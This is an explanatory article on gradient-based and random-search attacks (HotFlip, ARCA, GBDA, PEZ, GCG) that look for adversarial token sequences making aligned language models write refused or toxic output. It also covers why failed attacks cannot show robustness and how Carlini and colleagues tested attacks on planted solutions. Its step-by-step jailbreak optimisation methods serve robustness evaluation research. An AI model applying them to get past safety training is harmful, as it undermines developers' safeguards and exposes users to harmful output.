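# Why text attacks on language models miss adversarial token sequences that exist

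## What is an adversarial token sequence, and why is a failed attack ambiguous?

An adversarial token sequence is a piece of text that makes a language model produce an output its developers trained it to avoid. It need not make sense to a person, and may be a run of unrelated word fragments and punctuation marks. Researchers look for such sequences with automatic searches, known as text attacks, partly because real adversaries might do the same and partly because finding the worst possible input is a way to measure how badly a model can behave. That measurement is reliable only if the search finds adversarial sequences when they exist. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, showed that the leading text attacks of the time usually missed sequences that were known to exist.

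### Tokens, probabilities and embeddings

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that is still used in this research, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Newer models have larger vocabularies. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-3.2, 151,643 for Qwen-3 and 262,144 for Gemma-3.

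rOpenSci's *Using a GPT2 transformer model to get word predictability*, a software tutorial, gives GPT-2 the prompt "The apple doesn't fall far from the". GPT-2 receives this as eight tokens, because "doesn't" splits into "doesn" and "'t". It then assigns each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to 1. The token "tree" gets a natural-log probability of −0.281, or about 75%, and "table" gets −4.50, or about 1%. The log-probability of a string is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so "tree" followed by a full stop scores −0.281 − 1.301 = −1.582, or about 21%. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it to the prompt and predicts again.

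The network first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of real numbers stored in a table. In GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, as Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows. The computation after this step is smooth, so a small change to one of the 768 numbers shifts the output probabilities a little. But GPT-2's table has only 50,257 rows, and almost every point in the 768-dimensional space belongs to no token.

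Gradients are useful for quantities that can change smoothly. A gradient gives, for each adjustable number, the rate at which some measure of error would change if that number rose slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, the numbers that make up the network. An attack can instead keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the input, as Nicholas Carlini explains in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." This works directly for images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but there is no slightly different version of the token "apple" to move to.

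Computing these gradients requires white-box access, meaning full access to the model's weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access, but outside users of a closed model can reach it only through a website or a programming interface. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that white-box access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. If a white-box attack still fails, a lack of information about the model is unlikely to be the reason.

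Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages in training a modern language model. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of web text, which produces a base model, and then train it to follow instructions. The third stage, preference alignment, is meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Developers show it pairs of answers and train it to produce the preferred answer rather than the rejected one. The result is called an aligned model. The fourth stage trains it to reason on problems with checkable answers. All four stages change the model's weights, which changes the probabilities of its answers. A rejected answer becomes very improbable, but its probability never reaches zero, so an attacker can look for an input that would raise it again.

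### The attack as a search

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write this question as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target string, a sequence of tokens t₁, …, tₘ that the model should output. The attacker also controls L positions in the input and can put any token from the vocabulary in each. Call those tokens x, and call everything else in the input the context. The task is to choose x so as to minimise the loss:

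$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(t_i \mid \text{context}, x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Each term is the negative log-probability of one target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. The loss would be zero if the model were certain to produce the target, and it rises as the target becomes less probable.

Suppose an attacker can put ten tokens in front of the proverb to make GPT-2 finish it with "table". Without those tokens, the loss is 4.50, and "tree" is about 68 times as probable as "table". Once the loss falls below 0.69, "table" has more than half of the probability, and a model that always picks the most probable token must write it. A person might try sentences about a carpenter's workshop, but an automatic search chooses tokens using only the loss.

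With 50,257 choices at each of ten positions, there are 50,257¹⁰ candidate sequences, or about 10⁴⁷. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Two positions give only 2.5 billion sequences, few enough to test them all on a small model, but each further position multiplies the count by the size of the vocabulary. A model with 200,000 tokens, such as Llama-4, has about 10⁵³ sequences of length ten.

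The difficulty of a search depends on how common the solutions are and whether anything guides the search toward them, rather than on the size of the space alone. If one ten-token sequence in a million worked, there would be 10⁴¹ solutions, and blind guessing would typically find one after about a million tries. If one in 10³⁰ worked, there would still be 10¹⁷ solutions, but blind guessing would in practice never find one. So a search can fail even when a huge number of adversarial sequences exist. With guidance, even a larger space can be easy to search. There are far more possible images than ten-token sequences, yet gradient descent finds adversarial images with little trouble.

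### Why the target is the opening of an answer

Developers worry about harmful output, but the loss above does not measure harm, because nobody has a formula for it. In his talk, Carlini asks what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives dangerous instructions and 0 otherwise, and he has no answer. Even if we had such a function, its value would jump between 0 and 1, leaving no slope for an attack to follow. Carlini and colleagues add that to score a whole answer, the attacker would have to generate it token by token and then carry the gradient back through one run of the network per token, whereas a fixed target string needs only a single run.

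Zou and colleagues use a target string that opens the answer by agreeing to the request and restating it. For a harmless request, the target might be "Sure, here is a poem about apples". They give two reasons for not using a complete harmful answer. An answer can be worded in many ways, and the attacker's version may be one that the model would hardly ever produce. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas they wanted a single adversarial sequence that works for many. Targeting only the first token, "Sure", is too loose, because an input that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make that token likely.

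A model conditions each token on what it has already written, so an answer that begins by agreeing tends to continue that way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an answer's opening in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When they forced the base version, which had no alignment training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead gave aligned models the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. They also compared aligned and base models position by position and found that the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer.

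Later work suggests that training regularly produces this pattern. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical account, which assumes that a base model will continue a long enough beginning in the same vein. Under that assumption, each training step changes the early tokens of an answer and leaves the later ones nearly unchanged. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the alignment of current models as shallow in this sense. It also presents a training scheme in which the model assesses the request before committing to a decision, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment and away from the opening words. The opening is therefore a good target because of how developers have usually trained models, and a different training method could make it a worse one. A low loss on the opening also does not guarantee a harmful answer,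 because the opening is only a proxy for harm.

### The tokens an attacker cannot touch

Chat models add an important constraint to the search because the user doesn't write every token the model reads. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. To turn that into a conversation, the application inserts special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The question is followed by a token that closes the message, a token that opens a new one, and the word "assistant", and then the answer begins. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that those models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, including some specifically for this format.

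The attacker's tokens therefore divide the context into a part before them and a part after, and the model always reads the fixed part last. This fixed text separates the attacker's tokens from the answer they have to influence. Likewise, in the proverb example, the model reads "The apple doesn't fall far from the" just before it predicts, whatever the ten added tokens are.

Earlier research on text attacks often let the attacker write the tokens immediately before the output, a setting Carlini and colleagues describe as much easier. Position also mattered in their own experiments. ARCA, the stronger of the two search methods they tested, could choose up to 30 tokens, and its target was a few tokens of toxic text. Against LLaMA, a model without explicit alignment training, it succeeded 2% of the time when its tokens came before the user's question and 61% when they came after it. Against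 GPT-2, the rates were 67% and 84%. In all of these tests, fixed tokens separated the attack from the answer.

### Two readings of a failure

The same search did badly against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid toxic output, succeeding 6% of the time from the far position and 8% from the near one. It is unclear whether these low rates should reassure a developer.

Carlini and colleagues point out two possible explanations. Vicuna may be robust, with no adversarial sequence for most targets, or the sequences may exist and the attack may be too weak to find them. A successful attack would have settled the question by producing a sequence that anyone could test on the model, but a search that runs out of time looks the same in both cases.

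Schwinn and colleagues describe the asymmetry in terms of bounds. Let δ* be the largest change in a model's behaviour that any permitted input can cause. The change an attack achieves is a lower bound on δ*. An upper bound needs a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted input can cause a larger change. A failed attack gives a lower bound close to zero, which holds for every model, however fragile. Computing δ* exactly is intractable in most practical cases, and methods for certifying approximate bounds have scaled poorly even on much smaller networks, so in practice developers have to rely on attacks.

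Failed attacks on image models are ambiguous in the same way, but this was mostly not a serious problem for image research. White-box attacks generally broke undefended image models completely, so a failure against a defended model was real evidence for the defence. Researchers could also test the attack itself by removing all limits on how far it may alter the image. The attacker can then swap in a different picture, so if the attack still fails, something is wrong with the evaluation. Schwinn and colleagues observe that this check does not work for language models, where even attacks without limits needed considerable manual effort to succeed. Automatic text attacks also had success rates well below 100% against models with no added defence, where robustness is a much less plausible explanation for failure.

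Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones at finding worst-case inputs, and that the discrete searches were inefficient enough to resemble random search. This supports the reading that a failed attack missed an adversarial sequence that exists, at least for the models and methods of that period, but it does not show that every failed attack did.

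Carlini's talk explains why adversarial attacks matter even if no real attacker ever appears. If an adversary who is trying to cause a failure cannot do it, then the failure will not happen by accident either. The argument is good, but it requires an adversary who would have succeeded if success were possible. For images, Carlini could say within two days whether a proposed defence worked, but he doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. Researchers lacked an estimate of how often a text attack finds an adversarial sequence when one exists, and failed attacks on aligned models cannot provide that estimate, however many there are.

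## How do text attacks search for an adversarial sequence?

Most text attacks fill the attacker's positions with some starting tokens and then improve them step by step, keeping the number of positions fixed. The smallest step is a swap, which replaces a single token. In the proverb example, ten positions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allow 502,560 swaps. An attacker could run GPT-2 on every swap and keep the one that lowers the loss the most. But a search usually needs hundreds of steps, and each run takes much more compute on larger models. The main algorithms use gradients to avoid most of these runs.

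### Estimating every swap at once

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the estimate behind many of these attacks. It attacked a classifier that read news stories one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. In a story about the 100th birthday of South Africa's Soweto township, changing one letter moved the classifier's answer from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. HotFlip uses the gradient of the loss to find such letters, and the same calculation works for tokens.

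Suppose that one of the attacker's positions holds a token with the embedding e_old, and the attacker is considering a token with the embedding e_new. The gradient at e_old gives the slope of the loss in every direction. Multiplying that slope by the distance between the two embeddings gives an estimate of how much the swap would change the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{\text{old}}}\mathcal{L}$$

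The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. An attacker who wants a low loss looks for the most negative result.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The current token is at (1.0, 0.5), the gradient is (2, −1) and the loss is 4.50. A candidate token at (0.2, 0.7) differs from the current one by (−0.8, 0.2), so the estimated change in loss is −1.6 − 0.2 = −1.8, and the loss should fall to about 2.70. A candidate at (1.3, 0.4) would raise the loss by an estimated 0.7, so the attacker can ignore it. The formula assumes the loss follows a straight line between the two embeddings. The real loss is curved, so the swap may turn out better or worse than the estimate.

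The estimate is useful because it takes so little compute. A forward pass runs the model on an input, and a backward pass then computes the gradients, using roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. One of each gives the gradient at all ten positions, after which each candidate needs only a dot product. For GPT-2 this means 50,257 dot products of 768 numbers each, or about 39 million multiplications per position. *AutoPrompt* (2020), a later method of the same family, points out that this is no more than the model's own last step, which turns a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The attacker therefore gets half a million estimates with about the compute of three or four forward passes.

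A single swap is rarely enough, so HotFlip looks for a series of them. Its beam search keeps the b most promising versions of the text at each step and extends each by one more change. A series of r changes needs about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every possible change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols, a beam of 10 and 20 changes, that would take 2.8 million forward passes instead of about 200.

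*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) applied the estimate to token embeddings. It searched for a trigger, a short sequence that would cause errors when added to many different inputs, so it averaged the formula's gradient over a batch of inputs. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) used the same search on a sentence-pair classifier, starting with a filler trigger such as the word "the" and replacing its tokens one after another.

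Later papers often write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 everywhere else. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that looking up a token's row in the embedding table gives the same result as multiplying its one-hot vector by the table. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient with respect to the one-hot vector. Each token's entry in this gradient is the dot product of its embedding with the gradient from the formula above. Subtracting the current token's entry from the new token's entry gives exactly HotFlip's estimate. The current token's entry is the same for every candidate at a given position, so an attack that only ranks candidates within a position can leave it out.

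### Checking the estimate, one position at a time

HotFlip's beam search ranks changes by their estimated effects. *AutoPrompt* uses the estimate only to make a shortlist. It picks one position, keeps the k tokens from the whole vocabulary with the best estimates, and runs the model on each to find the true loss. A token with a misleadingly good estimate can still get onto the shortlist, but this last step corrects the estimate.

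Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) refined this method in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, with an algorithm called ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent). ARCA goes through the positions in the sequence (the "coordinates") in turn, changing one token while the others stay fixed. Unlike *AutoPrompt*, which takes the gradient at the token currently in the position, ARCA puts several randomly chosen tokens there, computes a gradient for each in one batch, and averages the results. It then ranks the vocabulary with this average, computes the exact objective for the top k tokens, and inserts the best one.

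Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging helps for two reasons. A single gradient is noisy, and it describes the loss only near the token where the attacker computed it, while the replacement may be far away. Averaging gradients computed at random tokens should better describe the loss across the whole vocabulary. In their experiments, averaging worked better than using the current token alone.

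ARCA can also search for the output at the same time as the input. For example, an auditor might want any French prompt that GPT-2 continues in English, whatever the English words are. Some of the tokens being searched for are then part of the model's answer, and the usual gradient is a poor guide to them because it reflects how an answer token affects later tokens, but not how probable the token itself is. For the last answer token, the gradient is zero. ARCA solves this by getting those probabilities from a forward pass, which computes them for the whole vocabulary at once. When the attacker fixes the target string in advance, as in the loss used here, these probabilities don't affect the ranking, and ARCA's whole advantage over *AutoPrompt* comes from the averaging.

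Carlini and colleagues tested ARCA but left out HotFlip and the trigger search, because ARCA generalises both and had performed better.

### Searching between the tokens

The other attack they tested was GBDA, the gradient-based distributional attack, which uses a continuous relaxation instead of swapping tokens. It replaces the choice of one token with a weighted mixture of all tokens, whose weights gradient descent can adjust smoothly. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* to change the answers of text classifiers while keeping the text fluent and close to its original meaning.

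GBDA stores a score for every token at every position. For ten positions in GPT-2, that is 502,570 adjustable numbers. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into probabilities that sum to 1. If a position has a 60% probability of "red" and a 40% probability of "blue", the model could receive 0.6 times the embedding of "red" plus 0.4 times the embedding of "blue". This vector is not the embedding of any token, but the network can still process it and return a gradient for all the scores.

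A mixture can have a low loss even if none of the tokens in it would work alone. GBDA therefore tries to make its mixtures resemble real choices. There is a standard way to draw a random token from a set of probabilities: add a certain kind of random noise, called Gumbel noise, to each score and take the token with the highest total. Taking the highest is an abrupt operation with no useful gradient. The Gumbel-softmax method replaces it with a softmax of the noisy scores divided by a temperature T:

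$$\tilde{\pi}_j = \frac{\exp((\theta_j + g_j)/T)}{\sum_{v} \exp((\theta_v + g_v)/T)}$$

Here θ_j is the score of token j, g_j is its noise, and π̃_j is its weight in the mixture. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the mixture is close to a choice of a single token. A higher temperature spreads the weight over more tokens and makes the loss smoother. Each step draws new noise, so the search lowers the average loss over many sampled mixtures.

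Guo and colleagues ran 100 steps of Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.3 and ten noisy draws per step. Because they wanted small edits to an existing text, they started the original token at each position with a score of 12 or 15 and every other token with 0. With GPT-2's vocabulary, this gives the original token a starting probability of about 76% or 98%.

The optimisation produces a set of probabilities, which must then be turned into text. GBDA draws tokens from these probabilities and runs the model on the resulting sequence. If that sequence fails, GBDA draws another, up to 100 times. The draws are necessary because a low loss on the mixtures does not guarantee that any particular sequence will work. In their comparison, Jones and colleagues instead took the most probable token at each position.

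Even real tokens can change when a sequence is converted to text and tokenized again. Guo and colleagues give the example of a sequence containing "jui" and "cy", which becomes "juicy" as text and is then split into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after retokenization.

PEZ also keeps continuous vectors, but it gives the model only real tokens. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced it mainly as a way to find useful prompts. In one example, PEZ searched for a text of a few tokens that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture of a night sky. The text it found contained "milkyway" and "campfire", the two main elements of the picture, along with some gibberish.

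For each position, PEZ stores a vector that can lie anywhere in the embedding space. At every step, it finds the token nearest to each vector, runs the model on those tokens and computes the gradient at their embeddings. It then uses this gradient to move the stored vectors. After the last step, it replaces each vector with its nearest token.

PEZ computes the gradient at the nearest tokens but applies it to a stored continuous vector, so small steps can add up. For example, if one token is at 0, another is at 1, and the gradient pushes right by 0.2 per step, a method that projects after every step and keeps only the result returns to 0 each time. PEZ's stored vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1. Optimising freely and projecting only once at the end also works badly. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which this projection greatly reduced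 a prompt's performance. They took the idea of a stored continuous vector from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. These networks train better if the optimiser keeps a continuous copy of each weight.

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent, the standard method for problems whose solution must stay within an allowed set. The study ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and returned the prompt that matched the image best, which makes sense because a step can replace a good token with a worse one. PEZ never compares the losses of several candidates before taking a step, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

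### One step of GCG

The greedy coordinate gradient method, GCG, returns to swaps. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023, describing it as a simple extension of *AutoPrompt*. In their comparison of methods, they used 20 adversarial tokens, shortlists of 256 tokens, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps. With these settings and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one step goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward on the current sequence, then backward from the loss. This gives an estimate for each of the 50,000 tokens at each of the 20 positions, a million estimates in total.
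2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most favourable estimates. The shortlists now contain 5,120 swaps.
3. Create 512 candidates. For each one, pick a position at random and a token at random from its shortlist, and make that single swap in the current sequence.
4. Run the model forward on the candidates and compute their true losses.
5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new current sequence, and go back to the first stage.

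Each step therefore measures the true effect of at most 512 of the million possible swaps, or about one in 2,000. A full run of 500 steps takes 256,000 forward passes to evaluate the candidates. Measuring every swap in just one step would take about four times as many.

The gradient only has to pick out a promising half per cent of the vocabulary for the shortlist. The third stage draws from that shortlist with equal probability, so the token ranked first is no more likely to become a candidate than the token ranked 256th. GCG then chooses among the candidates by their true losses. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) explains that GCG implicitly lets the entries of its one-hot vectors take any value between 0 and 1 to compute the gradient. GBDA searches through the resulting mixtures of tokens, whereas GCG only tries real tokens.

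GCG differs from *AutoPrompt* mainly in where it tests candidate swaps. At each step, *AutoPrompt* chooses one position in advance and tests all of its candidates there. GCG spreads its 512 candidates over all 20 positions, about 26 on each, and keeps the best one. Zou and colleagues call this a seemingly minor change, but it made their attack much more successful with the same number of tests per step. They also suggested combining GCG with ARCA, which still works on one position at a time.

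The fifth stage takes the best of the new candidates without comparing it to the current sequence. If all 512 swaps raise the loss, the search still accepts the one that raises it least. This can help the search leave a sequence that no single swap improves, but it also means the last sequence of a run may be worse than an earlier one. Some versions change this rule. For example, the GCG pseudocode in *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) accepts a swap only if it lowers the loss.

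The settings also vary between studies. Skapars and colleagues used shortlists of 128 tokens and 700 candidates in each of 700 steps, or about 490,000 forward passes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) kept the shortlists of 256 but used ten adversarial tokens and only 128 candidates per step. Geisler and colleagues also mention that the original GCG may only insert tokens made of ASCII characters (unaccented Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks), which makes the search space smaller than the full vocabulary suggests. Two studies that report that GCG failed may therefore have searched different spaces with very different amounts of computation.

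A second version of GCG searches for one sequence that works with many requests. It sums the gradients for all the requests before making the shortlists, and sums the losses before choosing a candidate. Zou and colleagues got better results when they began with one request and added the next only after the sequence had succeeded on the earlier ones. The same method can attack several models at once. If the models share a tokenizer, the attack can add their gradients, because each has one entry for each token in the same list. It could not do this with gradients for the embeddings, because the same token has different embeddings in different models.

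GCG spends most of its computation on forward passes for the candidates, which limits how much an attacker can gain from computing the gradient faster. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state during a forward pass. This greatly increased the number of successes per second for an attack that takes a single step in embedding space. GCG with a predicted gradient still has to measure the loss of every candidate.

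GCG and PEZ are still used, and not only for attacks. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) applies such methods to research on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations.

### Search without gradients

Random search is the natural baseline for all these methods because it shows how much the gradient contributes. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* uses a simple version called RandomToken. In each round, it replaces every adversarial token with one drawn uniformly from the vocabulary and checks whether the model gives a wrong answer. It stops at the first success and uses no information from failed rounds. A round takes much less compute than a step of GCG, so the study ran RandomToken for many more rounds than GCG had steps.

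A stronger kind of random search than the blind guessing described earlier changes one token at random, measures the loss and keeps the change if the loss has fallen. It can improve a sequence gradually, as GCG does, but without a shortlist. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that HotFlip succeeded more often than an attack of this general type that tried random character changes and used only the classifier's output.

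GCG becomes a random search if its shortlist includes the whole vocabulary. The candidates are then random single-token swaps, and the attack no longer needs a backward pass or white-box access, as long as the attacker can measure the loss. Comparing the two versions with the same number of forward passes would show how much the gradient helps. Comparing GCG with RandomToken isolates the gradient's effect less cleanly, because RandomToken also doesn't build on earlier progress as GCG does.

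The table compares the methods for an attack with a fixed target string.

| Method | What it optimises | Where it uses gradients | How it returns to real tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | A sequence of characters or tokens | At the current text, to estimate the effect of every swap | It never leaves them |
| ARCA | One token at a time, position by position | At several random tokens in that position, averaged to make a shortlist | It never leaves them; true losses choose from the shortlist |
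| GBDA | A table of scores for every token at every position | At noisy mixtures of tokens, to adjust the scores | It draws sequences from the final probabilities and tests them |
| PEZ | One continuous vector per position | At the nearest real tokens, to move the vectors | It replaces each vector with the nearest token |
| GCG | One token per step, at any position | At the current tokens, to make a shortlist for every position | It never leaves them; true losses choose among sampled swaps |
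| Random search | The whole sequence, or one token at a time | Nowhere | It never leaves them |

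## What showed that the attacks miss sequences that exist?

Carlini and colleagues released their paper in June 2023, three months after Jones and colleagues introduced ARCA. They first ran ARCA and GBDA on models in a chat format, where both attacks mostly failed against the aligned model. They then tested the same attacks on problems they knew had solutions, so every failure meant that an attack had missed a sequence that exists.

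### Thirty tokens in a conversation

Each problem in the chat experiment combined a harmless conversation with a toxic target. Jones and colleagues had collected the targets from a dataset of online comments, keeping those that at least half of the annotators judged toxic. Carlini and colleagues used a random subset, with targets of one to three tokens. They took the conversations from Open Assistant, a dataset of exchanges between a person and an assistant, and cut each off after a random number of rounds. An attack could choose up to 30 tokens. The model always wrote the most probable next token, and the attack succeeded if the toxic text appeared anywhere in the output.

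| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The margins of error run from one to six percentage points. GBDA did badly everywhere, so its results on Vicuna are weak evidence about alignment. ARCA did far worse on Vicuna than on LLaMA when its tokens came after the question. That result is consistent with alignment training working as a defence, and Carlini and colleagues describe such training as effective against the attacks of the time. But when the tokens came before the question, ARCA did slightly worse on LLaMA than on Vicuna. LLaMA had no explicit alignment training, so alignment can't explain ARCA's 2% success rate there.

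If anything, Carlini and colleagues' measure of success overstates how well the attacks worked. They counted as successes one case in which Vicuna produced the insult and then added that it was only joking, and another in which it followed the abusive words with a note that such language was inappropriate, although they found fewer than ten such cases. It is also somewhat unclear which aligned model they attacked. They cite the original Vicuna, but their link leads to StableVicuna, a chatbot whose developers trained it with human feedback.

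Carlini and colleagues attribute the low rates to the fixed text between the attacker's tokens and the answer. They point out that ARCA had succeeded less than 40% of the time on GPT-2 in the earlier study, even though it controlled every token before the target. However, ARCA did much better on GPT-2 in the chat experiment, probably because it had 30 tokens to work with instead of two to eight, and the target could appear anywhere in the output. The gap between the two positions within the chat experiment is better evidence that distance matters.

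Jones and colleagues had already found failures hard to interpret, because for some targets there may be no prompt that makes GPT-2 write them. They therefore reported a second success rate, counting only targets that at least one run of ARCA, *AutoPrompt* or GBDA had solved. On three-token targets for GPT-2, ARCA reached 58%, *AutoPrompt* 29% and GBDA 4%. This rate excludes the impossible targets, but it also excludes every possible target that all three methods missed, so it would not show a weakness they share. To measure how often attacks miss, a researcher needs to know that a solution exists without relying on the attacks under test.

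### Planting a solution or searching for one

Research on image classifiers offered two ways to get this knowledge. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues planted a solution in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). Researchers had proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial images, and stronger attacks had later broken most of them. Zimmermann and colleagues wanted to detect weak evaluations before someone had built the stronger attack.

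Suppose a defence is claimed to resist any change to an image up to a size ε. The researcher makes two groups of altered copies of one clean image, one with changes well within the limit and the other with changes exactly at the limit. The researcher then keeps every layer of the defended classifier except the last, and trains a new last layer to tell the groups apart. The clean image belongs with the first group, so if the new layer separates the groups perfectly, every copy in the second group is an adversarial example for the clean image. If it doesn't, the researcher skips that image. Otherwise, the researcher tests whether the attack from the original evaluation can find an adversarial example for this modified classifier.

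Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test, with a pass mark of 95%, on the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. For one defence, the original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although one existed for all of them. It missed the rest because a mistake in the evaluation code let parts of the network change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test. It also cut the real defence's accuracy under attack from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

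They compare this with checking a mathematical proof. A reader who finds a faulty step has a good reason to reject the proof, but hasn't shown that the theorem is false. Similarly, a failed test is a good reason to reject an evaluation, but doesn't show that the defence is bad.

The test can also mislead. Two of the flawed evaluations passed it. Four of the improved attacks failed it but still broke the defences they targeted, so an attack that misses planted solutions may work on the real problem. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that a test can be too hard, because the planted example may be harder to find than the original model's adversarial examples. They recommend also running a random search with about as many queries as the attack, since an attack that does no better than random guessing is almost certainly weak.

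Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, left the classifier unchanged and searched for existing solutions by brute force. Each of their small images consists of 3,072 numbers, too many to try every combination, so they let an image change in only one to six directions. They tested an evenly spaced grid of points within that restricted space. The grid had up to 531,441 points, with six directions and nine values for each. They also tested an equal number of random points and ran projected gradient descent, the standard attack on images, within the same space.

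On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with 20 restarts found an adversarial example for every image that any of the methods had shown to be vulnerable. Lucas and colleagues then tried a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which disrupts the gradient by making the classifier's output change in jumps. Adversarial examples still existed, but they were harder to find with gradients. A single run of the attack found them for 63% of the vulnerable images and 20 restarts found them for 91%, while the grid found them for 95%. In the six-direction searches, the gradient attack with 20 restarts found them for 83% of the vulnerable images, and the grid found them for all.

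### Building the test from rare outputs

Carlini and colleagues used brute-force search to build a test of the attacks that was guaranteed to have a solution. Brute force suits text because a fixed number of positions allows only a finite number of sequences. They first ran random sequences through GPT-2 to find unusual outputs it could produce, and only then chose a target from those outputs. If they had chosen a toxic phrase first and searched for a sequence that produced it, the search might never have succeeded, for the same reason that the attacks might fail.

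Their example uses the word "Barack", and the procedure goes as follows:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as "Barack". This text stays fixed.
2. Put a sequence of N tokens in front of it, run GPT-2, and record what it writes next. Do this for every possible sequence, or for a million random ones if there are too many.
3. Keep the text if the output is nearly always the same, with a few exceptions. After "Barack", GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama". But if the tokens in front are "The first name [", it is likely to write a closing bracket.
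4. Make the rarest output the target. Here that would be the closing bracket.
5. Give the attack the fixed text and the target, and let it choose N tokens. It passes if GPT-2 writes the target, whether or not it has found the same sequence as the brute-force search.

The fixed text sits between the attacker's tokens and the output, so those tokens have to affect output that doesn't directly follow them, as in a chat. In the bracket example, the attack has to overcome the strong association between "Barack" and "Obama" without changing either word.

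Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of tests, using 2, 5, 10 or 20 attacker tokens and varying the length of the target. They set the prevalence of the target at one in a million, meaning that about one random sequence in a million makes GPT-2 write it. The attack needs to find only one such sequence. About 2,500 of the 2.5 billion possible two-token sequences would work, as would about 3 × 10¹⁷ five-token sequences.

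The table gives the average share of tests that each method passed. Because the pass rates were so low, Carlini and colleagues also gave the attacks extra tokens. With five times the original number, for example, an attack on a ten-token test could choose 50 tokens.

| Tokens the attack could choose | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
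| Five times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

ARCA missed a solution in almost nine tests out of ten, and GBDA missed one in about 97 out of 100. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA failed more than two thirds of the tests. The guarantee that a solution exists covers only the row with the original number of tokens, because the brute-force solution has N tokens and filling more positions in front of it could change what GPT-2 writes. But the extra positions create an enormous number of new sequences, so the tests very probably still had solutions.

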